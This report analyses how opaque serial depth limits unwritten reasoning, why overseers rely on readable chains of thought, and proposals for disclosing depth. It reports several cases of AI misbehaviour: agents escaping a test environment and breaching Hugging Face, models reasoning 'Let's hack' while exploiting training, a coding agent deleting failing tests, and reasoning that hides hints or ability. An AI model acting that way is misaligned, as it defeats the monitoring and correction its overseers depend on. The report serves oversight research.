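A language model with low depth is easier to oversee because it has to write out some of its reasoning on difficult tasks. The driving network doesn't write any text, so low depth limits what it can work out without helping people understand what it does.

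### Deciding what counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that "interpretable node" has no precise definition. They suggest testing whether people can use the information at a node to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and looking at how the model learned to produce that information. If training mainly rewarded the model for imitating human text, its words probably mean roughly what people would take them to mean, but this is less certain if training mainly rewarded correct answers.

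DiffusionGemma revises each block of text up to 48 times. Its depth is 608,016 if the vectors it passes between revisions are unreadable, but only 23,571 if they are readable. These depths are 28.6 and 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the larger depth to about a third.

The bottleneck test by Engels and colleagues supports the smaller figure. In one version, they kept only the possible words that the model gave a probability above 3 per cent. Even in the first revisions, more than 85 per cent of these words matched, or closely resembled, words at or near the same place in the final text. The rest may be noise, but the researchers can't rule out that these words carry some hidden reasoning.

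They also found a case where the final text leaves out a necessary step. They asked the model to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor would need to see the revisions, not just the finished answer, to follow this.

### Redwood's version of the measure

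In September 2026, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research) proposed a more specific rule for what counts as readable. The resulting measure is NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. Developers can calculate it before training from the model's planned architecture, training method and use. A node counts as readable if it meets four conditions.

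1. The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
2. It can output only symbols that got their meaning from this early training, apart from a few with a known purpose, such as marking the end of a text. This excludes vectors, blends of several words and newly invented symbols.
3. The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the symbols as another kind of data, such as a code for its activations.
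4. Training does not adjust the model by passing gradients back through the symbols. Doing so would make them more useful to the next part of the network, whether or not they kept their ordinary meaning.

Ordinary training that rewards correct answers does not violate any of these conditions. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately avoid having to decide how much of such training would make written reasoning unreadable.

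They also count operations differently. A gate can perform any function of two 32-bit numbers, so a single gate can often do the work of several in the earlier method. Under these rules Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,954 instead of 4,490, although the model is exactly the same. Figures from the two methods therefore can't be compared directly. For a standard transformer, NLS depth is roughly

$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$

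where $d$ is the length of the activation vectors, $S$ is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives $26 \times (44 + 15 + 17) = 1{,}976$, close to the detailed count. Doubling the number of layers doubles the result, while doubling the length of the vectors adds only 4 per layer.

Sheffield and colleagues examined open models with written reasoning and found none with an NLS depth above 17,000. They don't know the depths of closed models but would be surprised if any exceeded twice that figure. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights in use. They estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will rise by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years.

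### Loops, diffusion and memory

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it chooses a token. Running the whole network $k$ times multiplies its depth by $k$, so 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 separate layers. A looped model therefore isn't necessarily deeper than existing ones, but a developer could add more loops. Doubling the number of loops would increase depth by as much as more than three years of ordinary scaling at the recent rate.

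Some looped designs share stored activations between loops, so an early loop for one token can use what a late loop computed for the token before it. Information then gets from the top of the network to the bottom without being written as a word, and the depth of unwritten computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. A limit on loops per token therefore doesn't limit the depth of a whole answer. A company that reports a depth figure would need to say whether it applies to one token or to a whole answer.

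Diffusion models fall on both sides of Redwood's line. LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens and blanks from one revision to the next, so their depth is that of a single revision. DiffusionGemma also passes vectors, so every revision adds to its depth. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that even token-only diffusion would produce reasoning harder to follow than ordinary text, and they consider a stricter rule limiting how many tokens a model can produce at once.

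Whether memory adds depth depends on its format. Plain-text notes add none, but if an agent stores activations and reads them back later, the longest chain of such memories sets the depth. The same applies to groups of agents, depending on whether they exchange text or vectors. A model also becomes deeper if it repeatedly adjusts its own weights while working on an answer, because the weights could carry unreadable information from one step to the next. Ordinary training between tasks doesn't add depth.

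### Two models with unusual depth

Two open models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have a much higher NLS depth per layer than other models. Kimi-K3 uses a form of attention that updates a memory at each token. This increases its depth only moderately, rather than with every token as in a recurrent network, because the measure uses the shallowest circuit available. Such a circuit can regroup some kinds of memory update, just as it can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds instead of keeping a running total. Sheffield and colleagues find the increase somewhat concerning, but less so than if it came from adding layers.

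They think DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result comes from a flaw in their definition. Each of the model's 61 layers uses a small, repeated calculation twice to rescale a table of 16 numbers. Each use adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. The calculation contains nothing the model has learned, so it could hardly hide a plan.

This can be only part of the explanation. Sheffield and colleagues also report that ignoring these calculations shortens the longest path by only 25 per cent, which would still leave it above 9,000. They suggest that a better measure might give less weight to long chains of operations that each take very little compute. For now, NLS depth is more useful for detecting a hundredfold or thousandfold change than for ranking models that differ by a factor of two.

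### Testing models without written reasoning

Besides studying what an architecture's depth allows, researchers can measure what a trained model does when they stop it from writing out its reasoning. One measure is the model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if the model can complete it at a given success rate. Gould and colleagues (2026) estimated time horizons for frontier models answering without a chain of thought, and Engels and colleagues cite the work as evidence that these horizons are getting longer.

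Engels and colleagues also cite a finding that recent models do better at mathematics when researchers add filler tokens before the answer. Filler lets an ordinary transformer do more calculations in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of sequential steps. A model's ability to reason without writing can therefore improve while the length of that chain stays the same.

A more controlled test uses a puzzle in which several paths lead out from one point and the model must find the one that leads to a named goal. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) finds that models can discover longer paths in a single run than earlier work suggested. They still fall well short of the small networks in a previous experiment, which handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly after training on a mixture of easy and hard cases. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) reports that models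 solve several times more hidden steps if training includes feedback on each step, not just on the final answer.

These results suggest that current models don't use all the hidden reasoning their architecture allows, and that a new training method could unlock more of it without changing the depth. But success on a long path doesn't show that the network followed it one link at a time. The network could join neighbouring links into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, covering a path of 16 links in four rounds.

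Tests of hidden ability come closer to measuring what an overseer wants to know, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that the results depend on how researchers run them. A model might do badly because it doesn't try very hard without written reasoning, or because it deliberately hides its ability. Researchers can train it on similar tasks to get its best performance, but this may teach it something it couldn't do before. A developer also can't run the test until the model exists. Redwood Research suggests that companies could report how a model's ability without written reasoning compares to its overall ability, either alongside depth or in place of it.

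### When the text stops making sense

NLS depth stays the same if a model's written reasoning becomes garbled during training, so a developer could report a low figure for a model whose reasoning no person can follow. Sheffield and colleagues designed the measure this way because nobody can predict before training how readable the text will be. They also worry that requiring clear text would encourage developers to train models to write reasoning that looks good, which could make it a less accurate record of how the models reason.

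The original definition can account for garbling only if an evaluator judges that the text is no longer interpretable, which they could do if tests showed that people can't answer questions from it. For Gemma 3 27B with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, that judgment would raise the depth from 11,662 to about 11.7 million, with no change in the architecture.

Readable text can also have a hidden meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in theory hide information in ordinary-looking words so well that nobody could detect it. One check is to replace the reasoning with a paraphrase and see whether the model does worse. If it does, it may have relied on something other than the plain meaning, although unfamiliar wording can also reduce performance. Sheffield and colleagues add that the paraphrasing has to be frequent. Otherwise, the model could complete several hidden steps and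 then state the result in plain words, and a paraphrase would preserve that result.

Depth is also a poor measure of scale. A thousand deep models that exchange vectors may together be no deeper than one of them running for the same time, but they can do far more unreadable work. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicates without readable text.

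Even for a single model, how much low depth helps depends on the kind of harm. Sheffield and colleagues expect that a model would need a long chain of reasoning to start an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company, because it would have to develop and revise a strategy. They accept that some harmful actions need much less reasoning. A coding agent that has learned to delete a failing test can do so without a long plan, so a limit on depth wouldn't force it to write down why.

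## The argument for avoiding opaque architectures

Keeping a model shallow, or having it write out its reasoning, may make it slower, more expensive or worse at its tasks. The argument for doing so anyway has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Oversight of the most capable AI systems now relies heavily on reasoning that people can read.
2. Opaque architectures would remove this reasoning or make it much less informative.
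3. No other method of oversight is ready to replace it.
4. Developers can build useful systems in other ways.
5. Developers should therefore not build opaque systems yet.

The "yet" comes from the third premise, because a good replacement for written reasoning would remove the main reason to wait. The argument also depends on a judgment about risk, that oversight is worth more than whatever an opaque design would add. People who accept all four premises can still disagree about how much a developer should give up.

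### Why overseers rely on written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the July 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, explains why a model's reasoning can reveal more than its answers. Outcome supervision scores only the answers. If answers that look dishonest get low scores, the model will learn to give answers that look honest, but nothing directly trains it to make its reasoning look honest too. The reasoning may therefore still show what training discouraged in the answers, including an intention to misbehave. Models that exploit flaws in their training have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

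OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities for their May 2026 report. They call the chain of thought the most informative signal that monitors currently have, and among the most compelling evidence for persuading decision-makers to act.

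In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Much of what people know about the incident comes from the agents' written reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Their motive would have been much harder to infer from their actions alone.

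OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their closed test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test. The system also checks a model's activations before other models read its reasoning and tool use, so the result doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributed to the alert.

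### What an opaque architecture would take away

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why models write down useful information. The first is necessity, since a standard transformer must use the text as working memory when a task is hard enough. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to reason in text even when they could do the task without it.

A model with an opaque architecture can carry a long calculation in its internal vectors, so it doesn't need to write its reasoning down. It might still write some of it, but an overseer couldn't assume that the important steps would appear. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* describes how, ten years ago, researchers expected to build agents from black-box networks that reasoned in vectors. Overseers could have judged these agents only by their behaviour, without seeing their goals or plans. The paper describes it as lucky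 that things turned out differently.

Monitors could miss much more misbehaviour if a model's reasoning becomes unreadable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monitor that sees only actions catches 60 per cent of serious misbehaviour, and a second monitor that reads the reasoning catches 80 per cent of what the first one misses. Together they miss 8 per cent. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, only the first monitor still works, and 40 per cent is missed, five times as much.

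In practice the loss may be partial. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor*, reports that OpenAI used a looped design, which it calls recurrent depth, for part of GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra is still much closer to an ordinary language model than to the hypothetical agent that does all its long reasoning in vectors.

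Doubling a model's depth could still make a difference. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that increasing a model's layers by a factor of 1.3 doubles the length of task it can do without written reasoning. By that estimate, a model with twice the layers could do tasks about six times as long. But the experiments behind the estimate used open models and had several confounding factors, and running the same layers twice probably helps less than adding new ones. The post also quotes Geoffrey Irving, who has been asking experts on circuit complexity about limits on depth. So far they agree that such a limit has to be very low to be of much use.

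The exact design matters too. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that if a looped model shares stored activations between loops, its written words could be filler while the real reasoning happens in those activations.

Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next-best model. For example, if the next-best model succeeded 20 per cent of the time, Astra would succeed about 68 per cent. The looped design may be part of the reason, but more capable models may also need to write less.

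### What could replace it

When overseers can't read a model's reasoning, they can still monitor its actions and use control protocols, which block or undo suspicious actions or make the model try again. UK AISI reports that the experts disagreed about whether these measures will be enough to prevent harm. If they are enough, the third premise is false for many uses. Otherwise, before releasing a model, developers will need stronger evidence that the model itself is safe, and opacity makes this evidence harder to get.

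Work on trained networks suggests that white-box methods can answer some narrow questions but can't yet show that an explanation is complete. Another approach is to train models to be honest about what they are doing. Taylor reports that many of the experts thought this could become a central part of oversight with enough effort. Most of this work is at an early stage, and the experts disagreed about whether honesty learned in training will carry over to real use.

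The third premise is therefore reasonable as a description of 2026, though it depends partly on how much protection people expect from monitoring actions. Language models already do useful work while writing out much of their reasoning, which clearly supports the fourth premise. That premise will be harder to defend if the monitorability tax (the extra compute or lost performance that a developer accepts to keep reasoning readable) becomes large.

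### From a preference to a halt

Few people who make this argument ask for an outright ban on opaque architectures. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta writing in a personal capacity, recommend that developers evaluate monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. On architecture, they suggest only that developers might consider whether to go ahead with a design that lacks readable reasoning, and document the decision if they release the model.

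The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, published a brief in January 2026, also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, until interpretability methods give similar insight. For example, a developer might reject a change that makes the model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. This norm is useful, but all else is rarely equal, because developers consider opaque designs for the benefits they expect. The norm doesn't settle when those benefits would justify less legible reasoning.

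Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026, wrote in an open letter that companies that rely on monitorability for safety "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability". Understanding AI reports that OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. They dispute the company's account.

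| Source | What developers should do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues, July 2025 | Consider whether to use an architecture without readable reasoning, and document the decision | Weigh it with other evidence about risk |
| Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 | Prefer architectures that need written reasoning | All else equal, until interpretability catches up |
| Taylor and colleagues, May 2026 | Preserve text-based reasoning and memory | Where possible |
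| Three former OpenAI researchers, October 2026 | Stop making changes that reduce monitorability further | As long as companies rely on it for safety |

The lawyers O'Keefe and Winter (2026) write in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warned that the shift to recurrent depth could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Tech Brew). He also said that it would be much less concerning if the design had only a few loops and adding more brought little benefit.

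Greenblatt, Pachocki and the three dismissed researchers all signed the 2025 paper. Its recommendations were broad enough that people who agreed on them could later disagree about Astra.

### Whether latent reasoning will take over

UK AISI lists this question among the main disagreements between the experts. If latent reasoning turns out to be impractical, developers lose little by avoiding it, but if it is much more efficient, every company that avoids it will be at a disadvantage.

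*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives reasons on both sides. A developer can train a looped model with a small number of loops and then run it with more, which isn't possible with an ordinary network. Huginn, a research model, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards. Recurrent designs may also become more practical as companies devote a larger share of their computing to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

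However, the largest looped models that researchers have described use fewer loops. Huginn had 3.5 billion weights and an average of 32 loops. A later model, Ouro, used four, and Loopie, with 20 billion weights, used two. This suggests that a small number of loops currently makes the best use of computing power. The post's author took this history from a summary by an AI model and had not read most of the papers, and the results may not apply to models as large as Astra. So we can't tell from this evidence whether Astra is the first step towards much deeper models or close to the practical limit.

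### When the written reasoning leaves out the cause

One objection to the first premise is that a model's reasoning may omit what led to its answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two question sets.

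METR replied in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. METR's researchers made some of the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing before it could use them. In those cases, the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used the hint. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because a model given a simple hint can copy the answer without writing anything down, even when the question is hard.

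Anthropic's and METR's results differ because Anthropic's hints mostly tested whether models would volunteer information they had no need to write (propensity), while METR's harder hints tested whether models could manage without writing it down (necessity). Korbak and colleagues note that most tests of faithfulness don't separate the two and use only simple question-answering.

METR's reply defends the argument only for harms that require a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks probably do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But they call it an open question whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, and they expect more exceptions as people trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. For example, an agent with access to a company's payments could do great damage in one short step.

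They also accept that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing. An overseer who forgets this might be worse off than with no text, because the text could create false confidence. This is a reason to treat written reasoning as incomplete, but an architecture that produces none would only give the overseer less information.

### If white-box methods mature

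Overseers may eventually learn more from white-box methods than from written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum allows for this, since its recommended preference applies only until interpretability provides similar insight. Overseers can also both read a model's text and examine its network. OpenAI, for example, already uses activation probes as the first layer of its monitoring.

The order in which developers make these changes matters. Korbak and colleagues suggest checking whether white-box methods also highlight the words that seem important to a monitor. This comparison is possible only while the model still produces readable reasoning. Suppose a new tool appears to find a plan in a model's activations. If the model also wrote down its plan, researchers can compare the two, and thousands of comparisons would show how often the tool is wrong. A developer who switched to an opaque architecture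 first would have to trust the tool without this test.

Nobody in this debate has given a precise standard for when white-box methods would be good enough. "Similar levels of insight" could mean that a new monitor catches as much misbehaviour as one that reads the text, or that investigators can explain incidents equally well. A tool could pass the first test and fail the second, because it can detect misbehaviour accurately without showing why it happened.

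### If readability declines anyway

Developers might see little point in giving up a better architecture if written reasoning will become less useful whatever they do. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". He attributes the trend to causes that don't depend on architecture.

In November 2026, OpenAI studied several possible reasons why a model's written reasoning might become less informative. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training could reason better without writing, and some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. A company that avoided every opaque architecture could therefore still lose much of what it learns from written reasoning.

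But a decline from several causes is faster than a decline from fewer, and architecture is a decision that developers make deliberately. They may also be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report on extra training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which in its basic form is

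$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$

where $C$ is the reasoning, $Y$ is the output, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before someone reads the reasoning, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a reader thinks an output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning always lets the reader become 90 per cent sure, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits of information.

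Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because training had compressed it. Monitorability improved in all three. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so it avoids the usual danger that a model will learn to write reasoning that merely looks good to a checker. However, the researchers had damaged these models' reasoning in known ways. The method also works on written text, so it offers no obvious remedy for an architecture that reasons in vectors.

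Protecting written reasoning can also conflict with other safety work. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible that some kinds of process supervision could make models much safer by correcting how they reason, but also make them somewhat harder to monitor. They would accept this if the safety improvement were dramatic and the loss of monitorability small. A rule that protected monitorability under all circumstances would forbid such training.

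### Which systems the argument covers

Go programs are opaque and superhuman but almost harmless, so opacity by itself is not a reason to avoid a system.

The premises apply to systems that need human oversight because they could do serious harm. Korbak and colleagues similarly write that the more severe risks typically require advanced capabilities. An opaque program that sorts photographs needs little oversight, but an opaque agent that can write software, send messages and spend money needs a great deal, even if it is no harder to interpret. Narrow systems can need oversight too, since a network that only steers a car can kill someone.

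A practical rule needs a clearer boundary. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would cover general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including models that a company uses only internally. It would exclude specialised image generators. It would also exclude Go programs and driving networks, however dangerous the latter might be, because it is about language models and similar systems. The boundary moves as the best public models improve, so a model that needed reporting one year might not need it the next, even though it was no safer.

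### If others go ahead

A developer that avoids opaque architectures may fall behind one that doesn't. Kahn cites studies in which looped models performed as well as standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Hiding part of the reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on it. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, accuses OpenAI of having "fired the starting gun" on a more dangerous race. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

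Each company's best choice depends on what it believes about the others. Suppose two companies would both prefer that neither used opaque designs, but each would rather use them than be the only one without them. If neither can see what the other is doing, each may switch because it suspects the other already has. They need a way to check on each other more than they need a promise, since customers can't tell from a closed model's answers how many loops it runs.

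Redwood Research published its proposal for such checks in September 2026. It would have companies do the following.

| What a company would do | Who would check it | Cost in trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Report the range of opaque serial depth across its near-frontier models | Outside evaluators, who could interview staff and hear from whistleblowers | Approximate depth, but not necessarily the architecture |
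| Share its views and evidence on how monitorable these models are | Outside experts, who would see unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings | Experimental results, with redactions in the public version |
| Publish a policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning | Outsiders, using information the company provides | A rough idea of how much it invests in them |

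For the first item, a company could report depth as a multiple of a well-known open model's depth. For example, it might say that its deepest widely used model is twice as deep as Gemma 3 27B, without revealing how many layers or loops it has. Redwood would also like companies to say whether their agents exchange vectors or store shared memories as vectors, because a depth figure can miss some of this.

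The reports would cover research prototypes as well as released models. Redwood points out that a company can abandon an architecture more easily early in its research than after building a product around it. Outside experts would review the evidence regularly, perhaps every six months, and possibly again when a new method greatly increased a model's depth.

The published policy would explain which architectures the company thinks could greatly increase latent reasoning and how it would identify them. It would also state what evidence would convince the company that such an architecture doesn't reduce monitorability, and how the company plans to trade off performance against monitorability. To help outsiders judge whether its actions match this policy, the company could disclose how many researchers work on these architectures and roughly what share of its research computing goes to them.

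Redwood accepts that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies it. A company could lose a considerable advantage if competitors learned from a depth figure that a new technique worked. But The Information reported Astra's use of recurrent depth before OpenAI had published any details, so secrecy may not protect this kind of advantage for long.

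The proposal would only partly address the race. Redwood asks for disclosure but sets no limit on latent reasoning, so a company could comply fully with a policy that allowed as much of it as the company liked. A company that stayed out of the scheme could also use more latent reasoning in secret. Secrecy is less of a problem with open-weight models, because anyone can calculate their depth, as Sheffield and colleagues did for Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The main gap would be closed models from companies that refuse to take part.

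### Commitments by companies and governments

OpenAI says publicly that it wants to keep written reasoning useful. Pachocki said in September 2026 that strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring was a core goal of the company's research, and that it had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. His comparison with GPT-4 describes the models OpenAI had at the time and sets no limit for later ones. Greenblatt asked whether Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI could easily turn up to get more loops, which can't be determined from the current setting alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with "thoughtful technical specifications", since other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

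Anthropic has shown that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay for safety, although its delay was not about architecture. In late November 2026 it postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By these figures, one company could pause briefly and stay competitive, but probably couldn't if it gave up a much cheaper architecture for years. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't react badly to the delay, but a single day's trading is weak evidence.

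Amodei also called for laws that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could check the kind of disclosures Redwood proposes, but he was describing possible legislation. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but it too only advises developers to preserve text-based reasoning where possible.

The European Union has gone somewhat further. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice turns the monitorability reporting that Korbak and colleagues asked for into a filing to its AI Office. This could help the regulator notice a decline in monitorability. But other companies and the public may never see the filing, so a company deciding whether to avoid opaque architectures would still have to guess what its competitors were building.

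## Designs that put readable steps between input and action

Developers can avoid opaque architectures in practice only if they have an alternative to build. Researchers have proposed several designs in which people can read at least one step between what a system observes and what it does. Most of these designs still use neural networks that nobody fully understands. The designs differ in where they put the readable step, which affects what an overseer can check.

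| Design | What goes in | Readable step | What comes out | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled specialists | A narrow body of knowledge and a task | Specifications that specialists exchange | A design or an answer | Safe specialists may form a risky whole |
| AI services | A request | Each service's inputs and outputs | A finished task | Services may interact in unexpected ways |
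| Process supervision | A task split into subtasks | The result of each subtask | An answer with its working | Developers may retrain the parts for the final result |
| MONA | The situation at one step | A proposed action | An approved action | One step may do harm, or overseers may reject a good one |
| Scientist AI | Observations and a question | Theories and their probabilities | A prediction | Someone may use the predictions to drive an agent |
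| Guaranteed safe AI | A system and a safety requirement | A model of the world and a proof | A system with a certificate | The model or the requirement may leave something out |

### Making narrow specialists from an opaque system

In his 2015 report, Drexler assumed that opaque AI systems would already be able to improve other AI systems. Developers could ask such a system for a more capable successor, but he suggested asking for a smaller one. The goal is the shortest program that can still learn a wide range of subjects when someone teaches it. In outline,

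$A^* = \arg\min_A \ell(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(A) \geq s$

where $\ell(A)$ is the length of program $A$, $S(A)$ is its test score after teaching, and $s$ is the score it has to reach. Drexler's name for this is intelligence distillation.

A program this short has no room for facts it doesn't need in order to learn. Vocabulary, for example, takes up a lot of space, and nobody could work out the words of Chinese from general principles. A specific plan for acting in the outside world also depends on many such facts, so distillation should tend to remove it. Drexler argues that people can discard a needlessly complex structure without understanding it.

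Developers would then turn copies of this learner into specialists.

1. They teach each copy a chosen body of knowledge and keep a record of what it contained.
2. They can distil the copy again, this time removing its ability to learn.
3. They restart it from the same saved state for every task, so that it doesn't accumulate information.
4. They connect it to other specialists through fixed formats, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications.

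In Drexler's engineering example, a person discusses requirements with a program that processes language and sketches. A second program turns the discussion into a physical specification. Other programs generate designs and test them in simulation, and another translates the results back for the user. The programs that handle communication with the user do no engineering. People can read the specification and the finished design, but they can't see how the design generator found it. They could still misjudge a strange design, although the simulations would help them evaluate it.

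The limits on knowledge may also be weaker than they look. Drexler accepts that what a system could infer from everyday information "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". His report is conceptual and includes no experiments, and AI development has since gone in another direction. Large language models learn language and facts about the world together from vast amounts of text, so they are far from the learner he had in mind, which would have almost no knowledge.

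### Opaque services with readable boundaries

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes an economy of AI services, each performing a limited task. One of these tasks is developing new services, so together they could do whatever a general agent could. Drexler expects the networks inside these services to remain opaque and looks for control at their boundaries.

Developers can choose what information enters a service, and a component can't pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages. Developers can also supply external tools. If a system can call a good physics simulator, efficient training is unlikely to build another one inside it, and the calls leave a record. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would be expected to use food-delivery services, but a request to a service that helps synthesise neurotoxins could set off an alarm.

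These controls work best when the parts aren't trying to evade them. Drexler's argument that a service won't develop unnecessary abilities also assumes strong pressure to save computing power. By 2019 he no longer thought every service's knowledge had to be narrow, since a translation system may need to know a lot about the world to translate well. An overseer could then rule out fewer behaviors on the grounds that the system lacks the knowledge for them, even though its task is narrow.

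Drexler also saw little practical reason to build a single general agent when services could provide the same abilities. Companies have nevertheless put a wide range of skills into single language models and built agents from them. A coding agent partly resembles his proposal, because it calls search engines and compilers that leave readable logs. But much of its skill is inside one network, and the logs don't record the computation there.

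Even a system whose parts are all readable can behave in ways nobody expects. Suppose one bookseller's program sets its price at 1.27 times a rival's, and the rival's program sets its price at 99.8 per cent of the first seller's. Both rules are easy to understand, but together they raise the prices by about 27 per cent each round. A £20 book would pass £1 million after 46 rounds. In 2011, two sellers' programs pushed the price of a biology textbook on Amazon above $23 million in much the same way.

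A person could explain that mistake by looking at two rules, but a system of 50 services has 1,225 pairs that might interact badly, as well as many larger groups. Drexler acknowledges the problem and says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He expects developers to learn which arrangements cause problems and avoid them, and thinks this is easier than containing one agent that modifies itself. This approach seems reasonable for failures that show up in tests or do limited damage, but it offers less protection against a rare interaction that causes a disaster the first time it happens.

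### Supervising the steps of a task

Drexler's services have clear roles, but developers may still train each one on its results. In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation developing an AI research assistant, argued for also supervising the steps within a task. Their process-based systems divide a long task into short steps that people understand and supervise directly. The system can propose how to divide the task, because people can check that step too.

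Their example is a review of studies on iron supplements. The system first clarifies what the reader wants to know and searches for papers. For each study, it checks whether the participants resemble the reader, whether the study was a randomised trial, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. It discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. The reader can disagree with one of these judgments and see how it affected the conclusion.

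Suppose a company asks an AI system to choose its next trial of a drug for people who have had heart attacks. One trial would measure whether the drug suppresses irregular heartbeats over three months, and another whether it prevents deaths over three years. In this invented example, the first has an 80 per cent chance of a positive result and the second has a 30 per cent chance.

If outcome supervision gives the system 1 point for a positive trial and 0 otherwise, the system earns 0.8 points on average for recommending the short trial and 0.3 for the long one. It therefore learns to recommend trials like the short one, even if a steadier heartbeat doesn't help patients live longer.

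Under process supervision, the system lists possible drugs, assesses earlier studies, estimates benefits and harms, chooses what to measure, and then recommends a trial. Experts score each step before the trial starts, so they can reject the short trial if they know heart rhythm is a poor guide to survival.

But in the 1980s many doctors thought it was a good guide and gave such drugs to heart attack survivors. In 1989 a large trial found that patients taking two of the drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. Experts supervising the steps a few years earlier might well have approved the reasoning. Outcome supervision based on deaths would have corrected the mistake, but only after patients had died.

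| Error | Outcome supervision, rewarding a positive trial | Process supervision by experts |
|---|---|---|
| The trial measures the wrong thing | Lets it through and rewards it | Catches it if the experts know the measure is poor |
| Experts share a false theory | Catches it only if the trial measures what matters | Lets it through |
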